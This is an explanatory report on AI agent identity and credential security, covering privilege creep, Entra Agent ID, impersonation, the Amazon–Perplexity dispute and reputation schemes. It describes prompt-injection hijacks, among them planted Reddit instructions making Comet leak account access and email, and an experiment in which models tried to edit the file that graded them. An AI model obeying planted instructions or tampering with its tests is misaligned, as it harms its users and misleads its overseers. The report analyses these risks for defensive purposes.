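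## Does one identity limit or widen the misuse of credentials?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that the platform's users had left exposed online. If many services accept an agent's single identity, a thief with its credential can do far more than with the password for one website. But the agent's owner has only one identity to cancel. Whether the added risk outweighs the easier cancellation depends largely on how many permissions the identity has and how many copies of its credential exist.

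### How permissions build up

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent starts in January with permission to read stock levels. In March it needs freight quotes, so somebody lets it write to carriers. In May the finance manager is on holiday and an urgent order is waiting, so the agent gets access to the payment service. In August it takes over deliveries and gets control of the warehouse robot. Each decision was reasonable at the time. But by December one identity can read stock levels, write to carriers, make payments and move pallets, even though the emergency that justified payment access ended in May.

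A long-lived identity can collect permissions for years, whereas an agent with a fresh identity for every order would start with none each time. Staff have little reason to remove old permissions. Excess permissions cause no trouble until an attacker notices them, but removing one might break a forgotten job, and when an agent lacks a permission it needs, a task fails and someone complains the same day. Security people call this buildup "privilege creep", and MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* reports that US and allied security agencies list it among the main risks of agents.

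Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read customer files and send email could leak those files, though either permission alone is fairly safe. Five permissions make 10 possible pairs and 20 make 190, but staff probably approved each permission separately.

The same thing happens outside the company. The supplier, the carrier and the payment service each decide separately to trust the name "purchasing agent", and none of them can see what the others allow. Anyone who controls the name can do everything that any of the three allows.

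### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to steal a credential. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. One of its programs was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so staff had given it permission to write there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory.

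One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. Hardy's example is a compiler whose code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when staff gave the compiler an extra permission. To foresee this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Privilege creep can therefore make old, well-tested behaviour unsafe.

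Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and the user's capability for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Prompt injection can confuse the purchasing agent in much the same way. Suppose a fraudster emails it to say that a supplier's bank details have changed. The fraudster can't log in to the payment service, but the agent can. If the agent acts on the email, the service receives a validly signed request from an agent with permission to update bank details. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar case where a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

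In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives its instructions and the fraudster's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary between the two. David C calls these models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage from attacks, since they may never be able to prevent them all.

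David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had just read a stranger's email would lose access to payments. With a persistent identity, permissions usually stay the same whatever the agent has read, so the wholesaler would have to add this rule separately. The rule would also interfere with a purchasing agent's job, which is to read suppliers' quotes and then pay the suppliers. The wholesaler could have one instance read the quotes and another make the payments, but the first can still pass a false price to the second, as happened with the forty pallets.

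### One credential or a thousand

If the attacker steals credentials, how the instances share them matters a great deal. Suppose the wholesaler runs 1,000 instances, and each day the attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising any given instance and copying its credential. Assume for now that these compromises are independent.

If each of 1,000 instances independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised on a given day, the chance of at least one compromise that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the instances share one credential, a single compromise exposes all 1,000, so the expected number exposed is 0.632 × 1,000, or 632. If each has its own credential, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. The chance of at least one compromise is still 63%, but usually only one or two instances are exposed when that happens.

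There are also arrangements in between:

| Arrangement | Daily chance that all 1,000 are exposed | Expected number exposed per day |
|---|---|---|
| One credential, copied to every instance | 63% | 632 |
| Four credentials, each shared by 250 instances | 0.24% | 221 |
| A separate credential for each instance | Practically zero | 1 |
| One master credential in a vault, with a temporary token for each instance | 0.1% | About 2 |

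The last row assumes that the vault is as easy to break into as an instance, though a careful company could make it much harder. On average the vault does nearly as well as separate credentials, but about once every 1,000 days the wholesaler loses everything at once.

The independence assumption favours separate credentials, but the instances run the same software and may read the same suppliers' emails, so an attack that works on one may work on all. In the extreme case, the attacker would have a 0.1% chance each day of compromising all 1,000 instances and a 99.9% chance of compromising none. The expected number compromised per day would then be one, whether or not the instances shared a credential.

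A shared credential is also much easier to cancel. Once staff discover the theft, they can withdraw the credential in one step, though this cuts off the unaffected instances too. To withdraw 1,000 separate credentials, they need an inventory of which ones exist and which services accept them. Software can work through the list in seconds, but if the list is 98% complete, 20 credentials will still work, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

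Inventories tend to go out of date. Microsoft advises customers to search every quarter for "orphaned" agents, such as those with no responsible person or no recent activity, and to have the responsible person confirm every six to twelve months that each agent is still needed. A forgotten agent's credential could keep working for months before anyone noticed.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is an attempt to combine separate identities with central control. Entra is a directory where companies keep accounts for their staff and software, and each organisation has its own section, called a tenant. The agent system has two main parts:

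- A **blueprint** is a template for one kind of agent. It records details such as the agent's name, its publisher and the permissions it needs.
- An **agent identity** is an account for one particular agent, which Entra creates from the blueprint. It has a permanent identifier and its own permissions, and it can also inherit permissions through the blueprint.

In Microsoft's example, several sales teams use a "Sales Assistant Agent". The teams share one blueprint, but each team's agent has its own identity. Each identity can have a "sponsor", a person or group accountable for the agent. An agent that needs a mailbox can also have a user account.

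The blueprint has the credentials and the agent identities have none. (Microsoft's documentation isn't consistent about this. Microsoft's page on blueprints says at one point that each agent has its own credentials. But when the security firm Compass Security tried to add credentials directly to an agent identity, it couldn't.) An agent working without a user signs in like this:

1. The agent's software presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
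2. Entra returns a temporary token for that identity.
3. The software exchanges this token for another one, which identifies the agent to the service it wants to reach.

This lets an administrator apply one policy to every Sales Assistant, disable the blueprint so that none of them can sign in, or disable one team's agent without affecting the others. It also prevents an attacker from taking over an agent by adding a new key to the agent's own account.

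The attacker can add a key to the blueprint instead. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone able to do this can act as every agent identity created from that blueprint. An ordinary application in Entra has one identity per tenant, but a blueprint can have up to 250, each with different permissions. The attacker's reach therefore grows as the company creates more agents and gives them more to do. This is the vault from the table, except that the wholesaler would need at least four blueprints to give each of 1,000 instances its own identity.

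A stolen credential can also affect more than one company. A software vendor can publish a blueprint that its customers add to their own tenants. Each agent identity works only in the tenant where Entra created it, but the vendor's credential can obtain tokens for agents in every tenant that added the blueprint. If forty customers each created 250 agents, one stolen credential would expose 10,000 identities.

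In a later post, Datadog Security Labs notes that those customers can neither see nor manage the credential, and compares using such a blueprint to granting the agent's permissions to an outside organisation. Sign-in logs can show what type of credential the vendor has used, but they won't show one that an attacker has added but not yet used. Datadog, which sells security monitoring, suggests that customers create their own version of the blueprint where they can.

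Entra restricts what agents may do, but it still allows them a wide range of permissions. When Compass Security tried to give an agent identity 1,041 different permissions, Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of those allowed were probably harmless, but Compass classed six as dangerous, including some with much the same effect as permissions that Entra blocked. Compass also found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity, so someone who checked only there could conclude that an agent had almost no access when it had a great deal.

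In Compass's tests, sponsors had no technical control over their agents beyond adding more sponsors. The blueprint's owners and people with certain administrator roles could change its credentials, so those are the accounts an attacker would want.

### The administrator role that reached too far

One of those roles, Agent ID Administrator, had a more serious problem. Microsoft created the role for people who manage agent identities, and its documentation described it as limited to agent-related accounts. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how someone with the role could also take over software accounts unrelated to agents, including any high privileges those accounts had.

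Silverfort, an identity security company, thinks the flaw arose because Microsoft built agent identities on its existing type of software account. A permission meant for agent identities also worked on the older accounts. Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026 and reported it on 1 March. Microsoft confirmed it later that month and finished rolling out a fix on 9 April.

The practical danger was probably small, because few organisations were using the role yet. But about 99% of the customer tenants Silverfort examined had at least one highly privileged software account. Just over half already used agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had over 100 of them. If Silverfort had found the flaw two years later, many more people might have had the role.

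So a system that companies adopt to control their agents can give attackers a new way in, even to accounts unrelated to agents. The system is also becoming a more valuable target. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for managing them. Agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now getting Entra identities too. This makes it much easier for a company to list its agents and cut off a bad one, but an attacker who controls the directory can reach agents from all of those platforms.

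Misuse may also be hard to spot. Microsoft says one of its main activity logs doesn't distinguish agent identities from other types, so staff have to combine it with the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents.

### A lasting name with short-lived credentials

Websites already keep their names while changing their cryptographic keys, and the security agencies want something similar for AI agents. According to the news site CyberScoop, they recommend giving each agent a cryptographically secured identity and short-lived credentials, and having a human approve high-impact actions.

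For one order of solvent, the purchasing agent might receive a token that lets it pay a named supplier up to £400 within the next ten minutes. A thief who copied the token would have an average of five minutes to use it, compared with about six months for a credential that staff replace once a year. The permission would also expire automatically, which prevents much of the privilege creep.

Microsoft (2026) has extended "just-in-time" access to AI agents in a preview version, which lets an account activate a powerful role for a limited time instead of holding it permanently. For some connections between Agent 365 and other platforms, Microsoft has also replaced stored secrets with temporary proofs of identity, so there is no long-lived key to steal from a configuration file.

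Short lifetimes don't narrow permissions by themselves. Otsuka and colleagues note that workload identity standards such as SPIFFE leave authorisation to something else, so someone still has to decide that this order needs £400 and this supplier. If staff get tired of making these decisions and make the agent eligible for every role it has ever needed, privilege creep returns. An attacker who controls the agent could then activate any of those roles, unless a person has to approve each request.

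A short-lived credential also doesn't stop a confused deputy from paying the wrong person within the ten minutes it is valid. As with web certificates, the renewal system remains a weak point, which in Entra is the blueprint's credential.

### Keeping authority fixed while the agent learns

Some agents change after deployment by saving new skills or updating their memory, so permissions that were safe at first may later become unsafe. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to let an agent keep learning without gaining authority.

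One proposal defines an agent's identity by its limits. The operator writes down the agent's purpose, the things it must never do and the most authority it may have. A hash function turns this document into a short digest, which anyone with the document can recompute each time the agent starts. The document leaves out the model's weights, memory and skills, so they can change without affecting the digest.

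A separate program, the gate, checks every action before it happens. It judges the action by its effect, since an agent can label an action however it likes. If the agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit changes a file of test answers, the gate treats it as tampering with a test. The gate is also meant to catch harmful combinations, such as reading a secret and then sending it over the network, even if the agent is allowed to do each one separately.

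The agent can tighten its own limits freely, but to loosen them it needs an update signed by the operator, which changes the digest. If the purchasing agent had worked this way, nobody could have given it payment access in May without visibly changing its identity.

Qin and colleagues prove a bound on how often the agent can exceed its limits during a run:

*P(the agent exceeds its limits) ≤ P(the gate misjudges an effect) + P(something bypasses the gate) + P(someone forges the digest)*

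The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the bound would be the same even if the agent learned a completely wrong rule about what is allowed. The proof assumes that the agent can't alter the gate or the document, which is a reasonable requirement but has to be true in practice.

The first term can become large for a busy agent. If the gate misjudged one action in 10,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 actions would be about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 instances. (Not every mistake would let something harmful through, but an attacker would be looking for the ones that did.)

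In one experiment, Qin and colleagues asked two small open models to fix faulty programs and kept telling them their code was still failing. In all 12 runs on its hardest type of task, each model tried to edit the file that graded it. Across all tasks, the models tried this in 27% and 31% of runs. The gate blocked every attempt, but it didn't make the models better programmers, and neither solved its hardest task with or without it.

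They also attacked the gate with 32 disguised actions. A filter that checked only names and stated intentions let through 75% of them, and one that identified which file an action named let through 25%. The strongest version, which monitored which files the program actually opened, let through none. That is encouraging, but 32 attempts is a small number. Even if they had been a random sample of possible attacks, the true failure rate could have been as high as 9%. All 32 also targeted files, where the effect of an action is unusually easy to define.

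Qin and colleagues acknowledge that no gate can correctly determine the effects of every possible program. The wholesaler has a more basic problem, because ordering forty pallets has the same kind of effect as ordering four. If the operator has allowed purchases, the gate will let both orders through unless someone has also set a quantity limit. The scheme stops an agent from gaining authority, but it can't detect whether the agent is using its existing authority for the right person.

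The digest also doesn't show which model is running. Qin and colleagues tried to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini 3.5 Flash with 24 multiple-choice questions about safe conduct, and the two gave identical answers. An operator could swap one for the other without changing the agent's identity or its test score.

A thief with the operator's signing key could also approve new permissions. The digest would change, but the wholesaler would find out only if somebody compared it with the digest of the version the wholesaler had approved.

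## Does it prevent impersonation?

Someone who steals a signing key can impersonate its owner, but many impersonators don't need a key. They can type another agent's name, copy its ID, or trick the real agent into acting for them.

### Three ways to fake an ID

Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on an ID. The deployer's signature lets the supplier detect two of them, altering an ID in transit and forging one in the deployer's name. To do this, the supplier needs the deployer's real public key, because a fraudulent certificate like those from DigiNotar could make a forged ID look valid.

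This signature does not detect instance spoofing, in which someone attaches a genuine ID to a different instance, because the ID itself is unchanged. For example, a dishonest employee at the supplier could attach the negotiator's ID to their own agent and pose as the wholesaler to a freight carrier.

To prevent this, the deployer can link the ID to a secret that never leaves the instance's software:

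1. The deployer creates a key pair for the instance and includes the public key in the ID before signing it.
2. When the instance contacts the carrier, the carrier sends back a random number that it has never used before.
3. The instance's software signs that number, the carrier's name and the request with the instance's secret key.
4. The carrier checks the deployer's signature on the ID, then uses the public key inside the ID to check the instance's signature.

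The dishonest employee has the ID but can't complete step 3. The random number stops them from reusing an old answer. Including the carrier's name stops a subtler trick, in which the employee sends the carrier's number to the real negotiator as if it came from the supplier, then forwards the signed answer to the carrier.

Cryptographic identity does not prevent impersonation if the ID's owner cooperates with the impersonator. Chan and colleagues note that people could lend their IDs but might hesitate because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation.

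### Names that anyone can copy

Few agents sign their web requests, so most sites have to rely on the "user agent" string, which is easy to copy. A scraper can use a well-known agent's name to access a site that allows that agent, and an agent can call itself Chrome to access a site that doesn't allow agents.

Browsers were identifying themselves with other browsers' names long before AI agents existed. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork by a former Mozilla employee, reproduces a string that Chrome sends to websites to identify itself, which also contains the names "Mozilla", "AppleWebKit" and "Safari". Many sites search this string for a familiar name and turn off features if they don't find one, so a new browser that gave only its own name might get a worse version of the page. Using another browser's name is therefore not good evidence of intent to deceive.

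### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) gave the company's account of its dispute with Perplexity. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant using its store while identifying itself as Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the assistant, so Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba argued that Amazon can't monitor or restrict agents unless they identify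 themselves, and that identification mattered even more because attackers could hijack Comet.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Perplexity had called Amazon's demands "a bully tactic" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Its legal defence was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

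Educated Guesswork largely takes Perplexity's side, arguing that a browser should serve its user. Amazon has a commercial reason to want people to see its pages, because sellers pay for prominent places in its search results and an agent can ignore those places. The post accepts that hijacking is a real danger but doubts that it explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have serious security flaws too.

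A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

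Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant Muse, which it says does not identify itself either. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

Request signing would probably not have prevented this dispute. Perplexity had declined to use even an unsigned name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, and it could also have declined to sign requests. Comet could then still have posed as a person using Chrome, although signatures can stop other programs from posing as Comet.

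### When the key is genuine

Two other kinds of impersonation involve a genuine key. In the first, someone steals the key and uses it to sign the carrier's random number, which lets the thief pass the four-step check.

The wholesaler can still discover the theft by comparing its log with the supplier's. If the supplier's log contains a signed order that the wholesaler's lacks, somebody else probably signed it. This works only if the wholesaler logs every order and the thief can't alter the log. If the wholesaler learns on Friday that its key leaked sometime that week, it also needs the supplier's record of when each order arrived, because a thief can put a false time in the signature.

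In the second kind, the attacker hijacks the agent without stealing its key. Educated Guesswork describes how Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated such an attack on Comet. The user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that contained planted instructions. Comet followed them, and the attacker took over the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail. A similar attack could make an agent buy things on Amazon or write fake reviews, and the instructions might be in a product photo on Amazon's site.

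Comparing logs doesn't reveal a hijacking. If an outsider plants an instruction that makes the purchasing agent order forty pallets, the order appears in both the supplier's log and the wholesaler's. Every check passes, and the record correctly shows which agent placed the order. But an investigator who stops there will wrongly conclude that the wholesaler wanted the pallets.

As a partial remedy, Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer or auditor could search a running agent's history for planted instructions and, if it found none, add a certification to the agent's ID. The auditor would have to see the whole history, which may contain private information. Alternatively, the auditor could test how the agent behaves at that moment and link the results to the ID. Either way, the certification could be out of date as soon as the agent read another email.

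### Blaming the wrong owner

Chan and colleagues worry that people wrongly accused because of an ID may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. Stronger cryptography could make this worse, because people may treat a "cryptographically verified" order as proof, while most know that a sender's name on an email is easy to fake.

A valid signature on a fraudulent request could often lead investigators to an innocent owner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 agents have signed identities and 100 of them belong to fraudsters. Ten of the fraudsters sign fraudulent requests, and the other 90 are careful never to do so. Over a year, attackers hijack or steal the keys of 0.1% of the other 99,900 agents, or about 100, and use them for fraud. Investigators then find signed frauds from about 110 agents, and about 91% of those agents have innocent owners.

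This happens even though only one honest agent in 1,000 was compromised, because competent fraudsters avoid signing with their own identities. If compromises were 100 times rarer, the share of innocent owners would fall to about 9%. Nobody knows the real rates, so a valid signature should be a reason to question the owner and check the agent's logs before accusing anyone of fraud.

An innocent owner may still owe compensation. If the wholesaler let an agent that reads strangers' emails make large payments without approval, it might reasonably have to pay for the solvent. But the signature doesn't show whether the wholesaler was careless or committed fraud. The delivery address and payment trail may be more useful, since they can show who benefited.

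When someone compromises an ID, Chan and colleagues would ideally like everyone with access to it to find out, including people who received it earlier. A supplier that recorded an order in January may have no reason to check the certificate again in March, when the wholesaler discovers that its key had leaked before the order.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Websites can also try to recognise agents by their behaviour, without needing the agents' cooperation. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran about 1,000 trials with each of seven browsing agents, including Comet and ChatGPT Agent, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks.

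The site collected a browser fingerprint, which included details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and a behavioural fingerprint, which covered typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

Some differences were obvious. The students' mouse pointers moved across the page, while the agents' jumped straight to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent pasted text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

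Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses visitors of a given type or wrongly assigns others to that type. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone and a perfect 1 with both. Cloudflare's free blocking tools fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

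The classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With both fingerprints, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may be too high. The browser fingerprints of agents running locally mostly reflected the computers they ran on, and the same few computers supplied both the training and test sessions.

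The perfect score also rests on only about 109 human test sessions. Even if these had been a random sample of human visits, the classifier could still mistake nearly 3% of human visitors for agents, or up to about 27,000 a day at a shop with a million daily human visits. The real figure could be higher, since the participants were all students at one university, and people who use screen readers or other assistive software may behave differently.

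FP-Agent can identify only the seven products it was trained on, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents get better at imitating people. With both fingerprints, FP-Agent's accuracy levelled off only after about a minute, by which point an agent might already have placed an order.

Behaviour could still be a useful check on a signature. If a request carries ChatGPT Agent's signature but the visitor types like a different agent, the site has reason to suspect a stolen key. A thief who runs ChatGPT Agent itself would pass this check. A hijacked agent would also pass, since it would probably type and scroll much as it did before. The check would not work for the wholesaler's purchasing agent if it orders through a direct software connection, where there is no typing or mouse movement to observe.

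| Attack | What a signature does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering an ID in transit | Exposes any change to the signed parts | A signature that covers the whole ID |
| Forging an ID in a deployer's name | Exposes the forgery | A reliable source for the deployer's public key |
| Attaching a genuine ID to another instance | Nothing, if only the deployer has signed the ID | A secret key for each instance and a fresh signature on each request |
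| Stealing the key | Makes the thief's requests look genuine | Short-lived keys, comparison of both sides' logs and warnings to past recipients |
| Hijacking the agent | Makes the attacker's requests look genuine | Records of what the agent read, spending limits and human approval for large orders |
| Passing as a human user | Nothing, if the agent doesn't sign | Restrictions on unsigned visitors and recognition by behaviour |

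## Can a misbehaving agent discard its identity and start again?

Whoever runs an agent with a bad record can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second, at practically no cost, and send the agent back as a newcomer without impersonating anyone. The old identity technically persists, since its key still makes valid signatures, but nobody uses it any more, so the complaints attached to it no longer do any harm.

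A signature can't show that two keys belong to different people, or that somebody has only one key. How long an identity lasts therefore depends on what its holder would lose by giving it up.

### Cheap pseudonyms

This problem is much older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to other groups.

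Communities protect themselves by treating newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. When strangers swapped cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to post first. This treatment makes an old name with a good record worth keeping, but honest newcomers have to go through it too.

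Friedman and Resnick used a game to find out whether a community could do without dues. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules last time. A cheat who can freely take a new name escapes this punishment. The whole community could instead stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single mistake or vandal would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues, in which newcomers accept worse treatment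 from established players at first. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, dues reduce the total payoff by about 5%.

### What a restart costs, and who pays

That 5% is low partly because cheating gains a player only one extra point. Bigger temptations need bigger dues.

Suppose an agent earns £10 per period from honest work, and its owner values money in the next period at 0.9 times money now. Honest work forever is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.9), or £100. The agent can also cheat once, for a gain of *G* in place of that period's £10. What happens afterwards determines whether this pays:

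- **Free re-entry:** The agent gets *G* now and honest earnings from the next period, worth *G* + 0.9 × 100. This beats £100 if *G* is more than £10.
- **Ten unpaid periods after re-entry:** Earnings resume in the eleventh period after the fraud, so cheating is worth *G* + 0.9¹¹ × 100, or about *G* + 31. It pays if *G* is more than about £69.
- **Permanent exclusion:** The agent gets only *G*, so cheating pays if *G* is more than £100.

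But an honest newcomer also has to work those ten unpaid periods, which cuts the value of entering the market from £100 to about £35 (0.9¹⁰ × £100).

| Rule | Cheating pays above | Value to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid periods | £10 | £100 |
| 5 unpaid periods | £47 | £59 |
| 10 unpaid periods | £69 | £35 |
| 20 unpaid periods | £89 | £12 |
| Permanent exclusion of cheats, no unpaid periods | £100 | £100 |

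With unpaid periods, each extra £1 of deterrence costs an honest newcomer about £1.11. Customers receive some of this as free work, but a developer whose agent costs £50 to build would stay out of a market with ten unpaid periods. The option in the last row is clearly the best, but it requires a way to recognise a returning cheat.

Deterrence also depends on how much the owner values future income. If the owner expects to close the business soon and values next period's money at only half of this period's, honest work is worth £20, so even permanent exclusion can't deter a fraud worth £25. An instance that exists for two minutes has almost no future business to lose, so a reputation has to belong to the configured agent or the firm behind it.

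### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In this example the possible gain is fixed, but suppliers trust well-regarded agents with bigger orders, so a good record also gives an agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this. An agent's record has a reputation level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both bring in business. In each period the agent can either choose how much effort to put in and earn a fee on that business, or take a share of the money passing through its hands and carry on with a damaged or new identity, possibly after paying a re-entry cost.

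If ratings change slowly and there is no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when:

*share the agent can steal > fee / (1 − discount factor)*

In their simulations, Gatta and colleagues mostly use a fee of 6% and let the agent steal 70% of what it handles. Suppose it handles £1,000 per period, and leave aside the re-entry cost and the value of starting again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its long-run fees are worth £600, but it could steal £700. If its reputation improves and it handles £2,000, the figures become £1,200 and £1,400, so the advantage of stealing doubles from £100 to £200. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees on £1,000 are worth £1,200, and a better reputation gives the agent more reason not to steal. A supplier who stops checking an agent's orders because it has a long clean record may therefore be making a mistake.

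Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing a cheat to start again generally deters more than letting it keep its name with a lower rating, because the old name still has a long history behind it. This seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick, who treat a new name as a way to escape a bad reputation. The difference is in how the market treats newcomers. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, a new identity gets only 1% of the business of an agent with a perfect record, so restarting already carries a heavy penalty. Where newcomers get more business than that, a cheat can keep its old name or take a new one, whichever hurts it less.

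They then add a stake, money that the agent locks up in proportion to its business and forfeits if it cheats. With a 30% stake, an agent handling £1,000 locks up £300, so it would gain only £400 from stealing £700. If locking up the money costs 3% per period, the agent's honest income falls from £60 to £51, worth £510 in the long run, so honesty now pays better. But a stake also reduces what honest agents earn on each sale, which gives them less reason to do good work. If the locked money could earn a high return elsewhere, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, though in the slow-ratings case it never makes an honest agent start cheating.

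All this assumes the agent calculates its long-term interest. A purchasing agent that obeys a planted instruction to order forty pallets of solvent isn't considering the future fees it might lose. Its owner may consider them, and a stake gives the owner a reason to protect the agent better.

### Twenty agents with permanent names

Language-model agents seem to respond to reputation. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, set up groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some inclined to help the group and others to help themselves. The agents played three games, five times each. The first was a version of Friedman and Resnick's game with different payoffs. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an agent could break its promise to share an investor's money.

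In Ren and colleagues' RepuNet system, each agent wrote short assessments of itself and its partners, with scores from −1 to 1. Agents could also pass on gossip and stop dealing with those they distrusted. By the last five rounds, cooperation averaged 93%, 85% and 98% in the three games, compared with 9%, 19% and 17% without RepuNet. Removing only the gossip made little difference, but keeping the gossip and removing the assessments cut cooperation to 46%, 29% and 26%.

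In the games as Ren and colleagues describe them, agents keep the same names, so the results show what reputation can do when nobody can escape it. The results may also overstate reputation's effect, because asking an agent to assess its own reputation could make it more cooperative even if a bad reputation wouldn't lose it any business. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, which suggests that these agents may be poor at warning one another about cheats. A useful follow-up would let agents buy new names at different prices, to find the price at which cooperation breaks down.

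### One party with many identities

A dishonest operator can also create spare identities in advance and use them all at once. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, examines this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which protect files by storing copies on several computers. If one party secretly runs all of those computers, the extra copies give no protection. The wholesaler would have the same problem if it asked five agents to check a solvent's safety and one company ran all five.

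Douceur considered using a hash of a public key as an identity. Nobody can forge it and it persists, but it doesn't show that two identities belong to different parties. A system can test for this by giving every identity a hard puzzle at the same time, since one computer can solve only a limited number at once. But a party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 1,000 members. If the puzzles don't all arrive together, one computer can solve them in turn for any number of identities.

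Vouching has a similar weakness. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, an attacker with three accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

*AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment system that limits what fake identities can gain instead of trying to keep them out. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and creating more identities doesn't increase the total that honest agents extend to the attacker's group. If that total is £500, it stays £500 whether the attacker uses ten identities or 10,000. But an honest newcomer has to find somebody willing to extend trust to it, which is another form of dues.

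### ERC-8004 in practice

The open registry standard ERC-8004 has been running on Ethereum since January 2026. It has three parts:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a token, which can point to a file describing its services. The owner can transfer the token to somebody else.
- The **reputation registry** lets any account rate an agent, except those of the agent's own owner and operators.
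- The **validation registry** would record independent checks of an agent's work.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
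| Never linked to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
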